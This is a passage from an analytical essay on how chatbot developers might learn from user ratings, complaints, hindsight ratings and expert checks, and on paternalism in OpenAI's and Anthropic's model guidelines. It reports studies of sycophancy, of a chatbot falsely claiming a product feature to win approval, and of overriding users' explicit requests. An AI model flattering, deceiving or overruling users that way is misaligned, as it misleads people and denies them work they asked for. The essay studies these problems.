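The developer now has good reason to treat the original thumbs up as a mistake. But the figure depends on which explanations the developer considered. Suppose the developer had also included the contrived one, in which reading a source changes what the user wants, and had given it the same starting probability and the same 80% chance of a changed rating. The probability that the user had wanted true answers all along would then be only 44%. Leaving out the contrived explanation is sensible, but the developer can't justify that from the ratings alone.

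A list of mistakes can also omit real ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends a more general assumption, called resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and mental effort. On this assumption, someone who trusts a confident tone is using a quick test that often works. The assumption gives more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer. It also treats people as trying to succeed, so it may exclude absurd explanations, such as that a user always aims to fail.

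Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. Thinking longer doesn't guarantee a better judgement either. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment used all their time and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.

Other researchers have studied cases where the assumptions are only partly right, or where people improve. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that allowing for bias improved reward learning even when the method for detecting bias was imperfect. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) considered someone who is still learning to choose well, as a user might be when gradually discovering which answers to trust. They assumed that the person's choices improve over time in particular ways. They proved guarantees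 for some methods of inferring the person's goals and showed that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### Using only the choices that agree

A developer can also avoid guessing at users' goals. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed ranking options directly by people's choices, but only where those choices agree. One option ranks above another if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice between them changes with the time, the wording or the order of the options, neither ranks above the other.

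Suppose the user now sees a right and a wrong answer about the same drug on three occasions, with a link to a reliable source under both.

| Circumstances | The user's choice |
|---|---|
| In a hurry, without opening the link | The wrong answer |
| The next morning, without opening the link | The wrong answer |
| After reading the source | The right answer |

Two of the three choices favour the wrong answer. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, neither answer ranks above the other when all three choices count. But the rule allows a developer to exclude a choice if other evidence shows that the user misperceived the options, for instance by overlooking information or misjudging the consequences. A short test of what the user understood could provide that evidence. If it shows that the user believed the wrong answer was correct both times they chose it, only the third choice counts, and the right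 answer ranks higher.

Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake in the same way, as a choice someone makes while confused that contradicts the choices they make when they aren't. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. The visitors get hurt because they aren't paying attention, and their behaviour is no evidence that they prefer the risk.

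The economists reject two shortcuts that might appeal to an AI company. The first is to follow whichever choice is more common. The number of circumstances is arbitrary, because anyone can invent more variations. People may also choose best in rare circumstances. For example, hurried ratings could easily outnumber ratings from users who opened the source. The second shortcut is to ask people which of their choices should count. Their answer is itself a choice made in particular circumstances, so the same question applies to it, and so on without end.

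The rule has limits when users can't check the answers. Without the link, the user wouldn't have known how accurate either answer was, and might reasonably have preferred the confident one. Reading a source later would let the user make a better-informed choice, but it wouldn't show that the earlier choice was confused. Bernheim and Rangel treat the information available to a person as part of what defines the options.

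Their approach avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified because it doesn't try to discover the goal behind a choice. But it still assumes that unconfused choices deserve respect and that certain evidence shows confusion, and neither assumption can come from the choices themselves.

### Acting on impulse

A user can also fully understand the options and still act against their considered goals. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a guest eating nearly a whole bowl of crisps at a party. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest what they want, or making it harder for them to stop. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted more.

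The researchers built a mathematical model of people using an online platform, such as a feed of videos. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. While the considered side is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. Each item also costs *W*, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. After each item, the considered side stays interested with probability *q*. Separately, with probability *p*, the item tempts the impulsive side to go straight on to the next one. The average length of a session, in items, is

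1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and its average net value to the user is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the part before the middle sign covers the items the considered side wanted. The rest covers the items the user then keeps consuming out of temptation alone. Each of those loses the user *W* and brings no benefit.

Use and welfare can diverge. Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.5, and consider first a platform that interests the considered side for ten items on average and involves no temptation.

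| Version of the platform | *q* | *p* | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other makes them much worse off. A company that looks only at session length can't tell which has happened. If it makes the items any more tempting than in the last row, the user's considered side expects a visit to do more harm than good, and the user stops coming. The company would see use rise steadily until people suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform can change only how tempting its items are, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves users with no net benefit.

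The company in this model wants users to be happy and isn't exploiting anyone, but it mistakes use for happiness. Temptation isn't always harmful, because if more tempting items are also more valuable, use and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model doesn't describe chatbots specifically, but a chatbot that ended every answer with an enticing offer to continue could lengthen conversations in the same two ways.

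Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of a person's considered side as the person's real ones. This is also a normative assumption, and Bernheim and Rangel don't take it for granted. They note that some people would trust the choice someone makes in advance, away from temptation, while others would trust the choice made in the moment, when the reward is easier to appreciate. We can't tell from the choices alone who is right.

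### Whether preferences are the right target

All these approaches start from what people prefer or choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, which a ranking of two answers doesn't record. A developer who doesn't know why a user preferred an answer will struggle to predict what the user would endorse in a new situation.

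Sometimes people's values don't produce a ranking. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may think neither option is better, but also not think the two are equally good. A single score for each option can't represent this.

Preferences also change for reasons other than learning, such as when people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that influence their users. If developers judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, they can't distinguish one that respects its users from one that wins their approval by changing what they want.

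Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant doesn't presume to know the user's values, leaves hard personal choices to the user and may refuse to harm others. They point out that much ordinary training already works roughly this way. Developers ask paid raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the ratings are evidence of whether it met those standards. Users who click a thumbs-up button aren't asked to judge the answer by any such standard. Under a standard of truthfulness, the upvotes for wrong answers about drugs would count for little, whatever the user had wanted.

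The researchers still consider learning from preferences useful for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result. But developers commonly use preferences much more broadly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the preference-based approach as the dominant technical paradigm.

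The best case for relying on people's choices holds even if people choose badly. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices may deserve to guide decisions simply because they are the person's own, whether or not they reveal anything deeper. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim adds that the main alternatives, inferring well-being from choices or measuring it directly, both face serious conceptual difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's result strengthens this case. If behaviour alone can't reveal a user's true goals, a developer who claims to have found them there must have relied partly on their own assumptions.

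Bernheim and Rangel also proved that no rule can rank more options than theirs without sometimes overruling a choice that counts. Their rule gives almost the same results as taking every choice at face value when those choices are only slightly inconsistent. A defender of choice can therefore accept that people make mistakes and still ask for specific evidence of confusion before anyone discards a reaction.

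Even critics of preferences often appeal to what people want. *Position* (2026) opposes aligning AI with aggregated human preferences, but argues that AI should be "accurate rather than flattering" on the grounds that people would want this on reflection. The agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for also depends on people's choices, though people would be choosing how an assistant should behave in general, not which answer they liked.

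Those two kinds of choice can conflict. In Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' experiment, people valued accuracy in general but knowingly chose falsehoods over an admission that the model might not know. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives a reason to discard these choices only if there is evidence that the participants misunderstood the options, and a survey answer about accuracy in general wouldn't be enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach would allow people to agree that truthfulness is part of an assistant's role. If it is, the model should have admitted that it might not know, even to someone who would have preferred the falsehood.

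## How can a reliable reaction be told from a misleading one?

A developer can't tell which reactions are mistaken from the reactions alone, and so has to look at the circumstances in which people reacted. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter demanding the return of a deposit. The chatbot writes a firm, polite letter citing a law that gives the landlord 30 days to pay, and the tenant presses thumbs up. The thumbs up is good evidence that the letter's tone is right, but almost no evidence that the letter is right about the law.

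### Five questions about a reaction

Five questions help to show what a reaction is evidence of:

- Could the user observe the thing they were judging? The tenant can see that the letter is polite, but has to look up whether the law sets a 30-day limit.
- Does the user have the final say on it? The tenant decides how firm to sound and whether the money is worth a quarrel. Nobody's preference decides what the law is.
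- Would the judgement survive learning the outcome? If the landlord replies that the cited law doesn't exist, the tenant may wish to take the thumbs up back.
- Did the response itself shape the judgement? If the chatbot called the case unbeatable, the tenant's approval partly reflects a belief that the chatbot created.
- Does anyone else bear the cost? If the tenant really did ruin the carpet, a persuasive letter could cost the landlord money.

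The same questions apply to the four kinds of misleading reaction:

| Question | Flattery | Confident error | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the user observe it? | The warmth, but often not whether the praise is deserved | The tone, but the error only by checking | The help, but not harm that comes later or to others | The wording, but not what other people would do with an answer |
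| Does the user have the final say? | On whether they wanted comfort, not on who was at fault | Not on facts | Mostly on risks that they alone bear | On whether the tone suited them, not on risks to others |
| Would the judgement survive the outcome? | Often not, if they act on it and it goes badly | Not if they discover the error | Only sometimes, and a user who got what they wanted may stay pleased | Often yes, because nobody sees the harm that a correct refusal prevented |
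| Did the response shape it? | Yes, by making them surer that they were right | Yes, because assurance makes errors harder to notice | Often, if it also changed their beliefs | Mainly if a vague answer hid the refusal |
| Does anyone else bear the cost? | The other person in a dispute | Anyone who relies on what the user repeats | Often | Possibly, whether the model answers or refuses |

Most cells have two halves because a single thumbs rating covers all of a response's qualities. A company should decide which quality it wants to learn about before it counts the ratings.

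A single answer can be decisive, so the answers don't add up to a score. A user's dislike of a limerick written for their own amusement is enough to judge it by, without waiting for any later outcome. But if the response could hurt somebody else, favourable answers to the other four questions don't show that nobody was hurt.

### What a thumbs up is worth

A reaction can be unreliable and still carry some information. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing its effect, shows how much. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's answers on some subject are correct, and that users give a thumbs up to 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, and they assume that users rate every answer. Out of 1,000 answers, the ratings would be:

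| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| 700 correct answers | 560 | 140 |
| 300 wrong answers | 180 | 120 |

The chance that an answer is correct, given its rating, is then

P(correct | thumbs up) = 560 / (560 + 180) ≈ 76%

P(correct | thumbs down) = 140 / (140 + 120) ≈ 54%

Before the rating, an answer had a 70% chance of being right. Approval raises that chance to only 76%, and disapproval lowers it to 54%, so even a disliked answer is more likely to be right than wrong. A developer who discouraged every disliked answer would discourage 140 correct answers and 120 wrong ones.

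What matters is the gap between the two approval rates, as the same calculation shows if only the approval of wrong answers changes:

| Wrong answers that get a thumbs up | Chance of being correct after a thumbs up | After a thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 37% |
| 60% | 76% | 54% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 67% | 82% |

A rating is no evidence of correctness when users approve right and wrong answers equally often, and if wrong answers are more persuasive, a thumbs up is slight evidence that the answer is wrong. To find out which case applies, a company has to check independently whether a sample of the answers was correct.

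### What the user complained about

A thumbs down shows that the user disapproves but not why. If the tenant writes "the limit here is 14 days, not 30", the developer can check that claim about the law without deciding whether the tenant is a good judge of letters.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such content helps. They damaged good answers to 500 difficult requests. For example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. A simulated user then complained. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, tried to improve each answer with and without the complaint. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

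| Share of problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The test also varied how much the simulated user explained. On a subset of the inserted errors, the smaller model fixed 49.2% unaided, 59.5% when the user said only that something was wrong, 65.9% when the user identified the problem, and 80.8% when the user explained the solution. Saying that there was an error raised the fix rate by about ten percentage points, and the details added another 21. The simulated user was always right that there was an error, so a real thumbs down would be less useful.

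The results for real complaints call for more caution. On these cases, an AI judge agreed only weakly with a human checker. The judge also counted a problem as fixed if the new answer did what the user had asked, so an answer that adopted a user's mistaken correction could have counted as a success. The results show that models can act on complaints, but they don't show that the complaints were right.

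A complaint can also be valid only for the person who made it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan is adding a requirement to the request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it classified 47.9% as applying to everyone. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications. The other complaints may help to personalise answers for the users who made them, but they are poor training data for a model that everyone uses.

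AI judges often missed the improvements. The researchers selected cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two answers was better. For the larger model's answers, it chose the fixed one 54.6% of the time when the errors were inserted and 34% when the complaints were real. Ties counted as misses, so guessing wouldn't score 50%. The judge seemed drawn to changes in style. Models were also worse at judging repairs they couldn't have made without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 87.7% of the correct repairs when it could fix the error unaided, but 72.2% when it had needed the complaint.

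A user who has tried the answer may therefore know something that neither the model nor its judge does. But many users don't pass it on clearly. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) had trouble putting the problem into words, and some gave up after the model had got basic things wrong more than twice. Finding complaints automatically is error-prone too. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' earlier study of real chats, only 58 of the 134 passages their method marked as feedback matched the ones they had marked by hand.

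### Ratings after the outcome

A hindsight rating is a user's judgement of a response after seeing the results of relying on it. Real outcomes take time, and it would be wrong to let people be harmed just to collect better ratings, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the outcomes in *RLHS*.

In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three products, but the shopper can't. Another language model plays the shopper, decides whether to buy, and picks which of two conversations served it better. In the standard version of the training, the simulated shopper judges right after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it first learns whether the product it bought had the feature.

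Suppose that the right television is worth 1 to the shopper, the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0, and that none of the three has 8K resolution. A chatbot that falsely claims one of them does, and makes the shopper 90% sure of it, creates an expected value of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

If the chatbot is honest, the shopper expects a value of 0, because they will buy nothing. The false claim raises the expected value to 0.8, so it gets the higher immediate rating. After the purchase, the false claim has a value of −1, compared with 0 for honesty, so honesty gets the higher rating in hindsight. The two ratings differ because the chatbot can change what the shopper expects but not what the television can do.

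Liang and colleagues argue that this protection remains even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, provided that the simulator doesn't base them on what the chatbot said. Exaggeration then can't improve the outcome the shopper sees. In their simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the shopper's decisions below that of buying nothing, while training on hindsight ratings raised both.

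They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who each had a requirement for the product. Participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy and another after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
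| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returning the product | 64% | 23% |

A company normally sees only the first row, and can't infer the other three from it. However, the participants didn't spend their own money, and shopping for one feature is an unusually easy case because a single fact in a table of specifications settles whether the advice was good, which isn't true of advice about whether to leave a job.

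A simulator can also share the chatbot's mistakes. If both models treat a useless remedy as effective, the simulated patient will recover and the training will reward the bad advice, even though nobody exaggerated. Real outcomes can mislead for a different reason, because they depend partly on luck. If a chatbot sensibly warns someone against a risky investment that then doubles in value, that person may rate the warning badly.

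Real hindsight ratings are scarce. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when an email on a similar subject suggested they might have acted on it. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 such conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy before one of them pointed out that it was no longer in force.

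Of the five measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and only barely (p = 0.045). With eight participants, that is weak evidence of a general decline. Later ratings are also hard to collect. Six in ten conversations never got a second rating, even though the volunteers were paid, and two days is too soon to judge most advice about a career or a marriage. The regrets that Sharma and colleagues found among Claude users are also an incomplete record, because they include only those that users mentioned in the chat.

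Other people never learn that they were misled. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. For the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. The table shows how often the assistant then persuaded them.

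| Assistant's record | People told the right answer each time | People not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who learned the answers adjusted their trust sensibly. The others trusted the two assistants about equally, with no reliable difference between 38% and 48%. The questions were hard enough that people tended to do no better than chance on their own, so they had little to check the assistant against. The same is true of many people who ask a chatbot about medicine or law, and a second rating from them wouldn't reveal the problem either. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

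### Asking experts

When the outcome comes too late or not at all, a company can ask people who know the subject to check the response. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared how experts and ordinary raters judged replies to people in distress. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts in its default style, as a close friend, and as a therapist. The replies written as a friend more often endorsed the poster's interpretation of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame, while those written as a therapist more often offered another interpretation. Both were more comforting than the default replies.

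Ninety-four ordinary raters found the three styles about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. When asked directly about particular behaviours, the majority noticed 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained experts both identified. They wrongly reported an endorsement in 14% of the cases where both experts saw none.

The direct question was still much more useful than the helpfulness rating, which barely distinguished the styles. If 30% of replies contain an endorsement, then by Bayes' rule a rater's report of one raises the probability that the reply contains one to about 65%, and no report lowers it to about 17%. A company that wants to know whether its model takes sides should therefore ask raters whether it did, rather than whether they liked the reply.

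Other comparisons favour experts over crowds. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where experts marked a reply as dismissive, at least one crowdworker had read it as validating or understanding. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that crowdworkers agreed with experts much less than two AI judges did when rating summaries for coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, though, both the crowd and the AI judges disagreed with the experts.

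But experts also disagree with one another, and Chi and colleagues found that they disagreed most about endorsement, the quality that ordinary raters missed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two experts' agreement was 0.80 on comfort and 0.40 on endorsement. The 18 out of 30 figure covers only cases where the experts agreed, which were probably the clearest.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI responses about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake would matter most, and their ratings could differ by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put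 safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each approach is. But averaging their views may not help, because a response halfway between directing someone to emergency care and keeping them talking might satisfy none of the three. More experts can settle what dose of a drug is safe, but how directive a chatbot should be with a person in crisis is partly a question of values. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving such disagreements in the data.

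### Helping raters find errors

Experts are expensive, so companies also try to make ordinary raters more accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on factual claims, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers that careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web matched 87.7% of these labels. Online workers matched 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

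The AI checker was least reliable when repeated attempts gave different verdicts. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people various parts of the fact-checker's work. Search results and quotations without the AI's verdict helped most. When the verdict was right, they raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, they did no harm. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%. Showing the verdict together with the AI's reasoning helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than unaided raters because they trusted the confident explanation.

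After more practice, raters from the same pool matched 82.7% of the labels without help, and the quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A company that adopts such a tool would need to keep testing whether it helps. The method also depends on evidence that a search can find, so it suits the tenant's question about the law better than a question about who was at fault in a quarrel.

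### Checking many cheap ratings against a few careful ones

A company can also collect a small number of careful judgements and use them to correct a much larger number of quick ones. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) did this with AI judges of medical reasoning in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. Without correction, the judges varied widely in how often they agreed with physicians. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with one another, but GPT-5 did so 30% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 28%.

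The researchers then trained a smaller model on physicians' scores for two to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks, and on three it matched or exceeded the agreement among physicians. But a model trained this way also learns the physicians' leniency. GPT-5 was credited with solving 42% of a set of difficult cases from roughly the first 40 words when the right diagnosis only had to appear in its list of ten, but just 12% when only its top diagnosis counted.

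Uncorrected AI judges can be too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians when assessing whether responses showed appropriate uncertainty. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI judges scored safety almost a point lower than clinicians did. Agreement among several AI judges therefore doesn't show that they are right, and a developer can't fix their bias by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

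A correction based on human judgements is only as good as those judgements. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched LMArena visitors' choices 68% of the time. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses a random 10% of such votes to correct an AI judge's verdicts on the rest. Both papers treat the votes as correct. That makes sense for predicting a popularity ranking, but a judge corrected this way would reproduce voters' mistakes about which answers are accurate.

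Averages can hide errors even when the trusted measure is sound. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, combined users' star ratings of a health chatbot with checks on whether its tools worked, such as whether a chart had labelled axes. They estimated that always using a tool would give the best combined score overall, but would do worse on both measures for people with low health literacy and high confidence in themselves. The estimates come from seven students, so they illustrate the risk but don't show how common it is.

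Meta's chatbot team relied mainly on trained annotators and gave predicted user reactions a smaller role. A company that wants to use thumbs ratings more directly could have experts check a random sample of answers, and so learn how often users approve right and wrong ones. In the example with 1,000 answers, those rates were 80% and 60%. If a share *c* of answers is correct, the overall approval rate is

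0.8*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*)

With *c* at 70%, approval is 74%. Suppose the company releases a new version and approval rises to 77%. If users still approve 60% of wrong answers, the formula gives *c* = 85%, a large improvement. But if the new version's errors are more persuasive and users approve 70% of them, *c* is still 70%, and approval rose only because users missed more mistakes. To find out which happened, the company needs experts to check a fresh sample of the new version's answers.

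## When may a developer set a user's wishes aside?

If experts find that users often approve wrong answers, a company has a reason to give that approval less weight in training. But it is then putting its own view of what served users ahead of what they told it. Critics can fairly call this paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good.

### The objection from paternalism

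Suppose a widower talks to a warm, agreeable chatbot every evening and rates it highly. The company decides that such conversations are sycophantic, ignores the ratings and trains a less warm model. It knows only how a classifier labelled some text, while the widower knows what his evenings were like before he had the chatbot. He didn't ask for protection, and he has nobody to appeal to. The company applies the same judgement to millions of other people whose lives it knows no better.

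The developer also has interests of its own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A company with that goal can easily persuade itself that the answer least likely to get it sued is also the best one for the user. If a popular model is expensive to run, the company may also find it convenient to describe the people who want to keep it as dependent.

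If the company treats praise as a sign of manipulation and complaints as a sign of dependence, no user reaction could show that it was wrong. The company also can't appeal to what people really want, since their behaviour alone doesn't reveal it.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains why its models follow a ranked set of instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity directly. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

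The usual reply is that a developer also makes choices for users when it trains on their raw reactions. It decides to show a thumbs-up button right after the answer and not to ask again a month later, and it decides how much each press counts. The few users who press the buttons then shape the model that everyone else gets, including people who would have preferred a less agreeable one. The widower may have meant his thumbs up as a "thank you", and he probably didn't intend it as advice on how the model should treat a stranger.

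This reply shows that the company can't avoid responsibility by pointing to its users' ratings, but not that its judgement is better than theirs. The objection is also much stronger against refusing a user's request than against ignoring a thumbs up during training, because a user whose rating was ignored can still ask for and get the same kind of answer. That stops being true if training has changed the model so much that asking no longer works, so a company that discounts approval of warm answers should check that people who ask for warmth can still get it.

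The company's motives also differ from case to case. A company that discounts users' approval of flattery may see people use its product less, while one that discounts complaints about refusals may be protecting itself from lawsuits. Discounting the complaints deserves closer scrutiny, because the company would have a reason to do it even if the complaints were right. Discounting approval of flattery can also benefit the company, since a scandal over flattery, like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update, is bad for business.

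### What OpenAI leaves to the user

The 2025 *Model Spec* gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the "root" rules. Users can change a user-level default only by an explicit instruction, and only if the business whose product they are using hasn't ruled out the change. Even hints, such as the user's history or the tone of a request, can override guidelines, which are the lowest level.

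The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default. The facts in an answer shouldn't change because the user has stated an opinion, and someone who asks for a critique should get constructive criticism. In one example, a user asks what the model thinks of a haiku that ignores the traditional syllable count, and OpenAI marks a reply that only praises it as a violation. The user could still ask for only encouragement, but enjoying praise doesn't change the default, because enjoyment isn't an instruction. OpenAI explains in its account of the rules that defaults such as truthfulness shouldn't shift unnoticed, and that an explicit request keeps the change visible.

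These levels govern what a model does in a conversation, but a company could apply the same distinction in training. It could let users' reactions adjust the tone and length of responses, where a hint is enough, but require more than a thumbs up before changing what the model presents as true.

OpenAI already sets some user reactions aside. Its *Model Spec* ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even if the wrong answer is hedged. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated these the other way around, but OpenAI's ranking is easier to defend because it matches the principle those participants tended to endorse when asked.

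OpenAI's treatment of personal decisions is more debatable. If a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model should briefly mention this and then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user who is fed up with being passed over for promotion asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. Because the user has previously mentioned saving for a home, the model pauses before drafting and suggests other paths. OpenAI counts writing the letter straight away as a violation. A friend might well pause too, but the user has asked for a letter, and an old remark about a house may no longer reflect their priorities. The model could have raised the conflict and respected the user's decision by putting one sentence of concern above the finished letter.

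OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) describes the aim as "guiding—not deciding". If someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. The *Model Spec* has a similar example under a root rule that protects users' relationships with other people, so explicitly asking for a verdict may not change the response. Caution is reasonable because the model has heard only one side. But if a user understands that and still wants a blunt opinion, OpenAI is overriding the user's request in the name of the user's autonomy.

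The same post says that OpenAI cares more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It also says that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. People whom ChatGPT helps, it adds, will want to subscribe. These measures can conflict because flattery also makes people more willing to return, so the company can't tell from return visits whether it has helped people or flattered them. OpenAI's root rules forbid the model to pursue revenue, and the company says it aims to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders can't check that commitment without knowing how much weight OpenAI gives return visits when it chooses between models.

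OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. According to the new text, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that optimises for immediate approval fails people in situations they hadn't anticipated, but one that privately decides what they "really" want is "risking paternalism or worse". The model should therefore consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or time to think. It can point out that the user might regret an angry email, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision.

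This rule is sensible in a single conversation, because the user is there to answer. It is harder to apply in training. A company that discounts a thumbs up because it expects the user would have withdrawn it on reflection is relying on such a prediction, and usually nobody asks the user. Hindsight ratings would let some users decide for themselves whether to withdraw their approval.

### What Anthropic leaves to the user

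Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the model more room for judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution says Claude should give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and should avoid flattery and efforts to increase engagement. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

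The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case relying on Claude is fine. If they have said they want to improve their skills, the same help may serve them badly. Claude can provide emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

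| Matter | OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) | Anthropic's constitution (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The user decides, even through hints | The user can ask for changes, such as harsh feedback |
| Truthfulness | A default that an explicit instruction can change | Close to an absolute rule, though fiction and role-play don't count as lying |
| A risky personal choice | The model mentions a concern, then respects the decision | Claude weighs welfare against autonomy, and generally leans towards autonomy if only the user is at risk |
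| Emotional reliance | A root rule protects the user's relationships with other people | Claude judges whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection |

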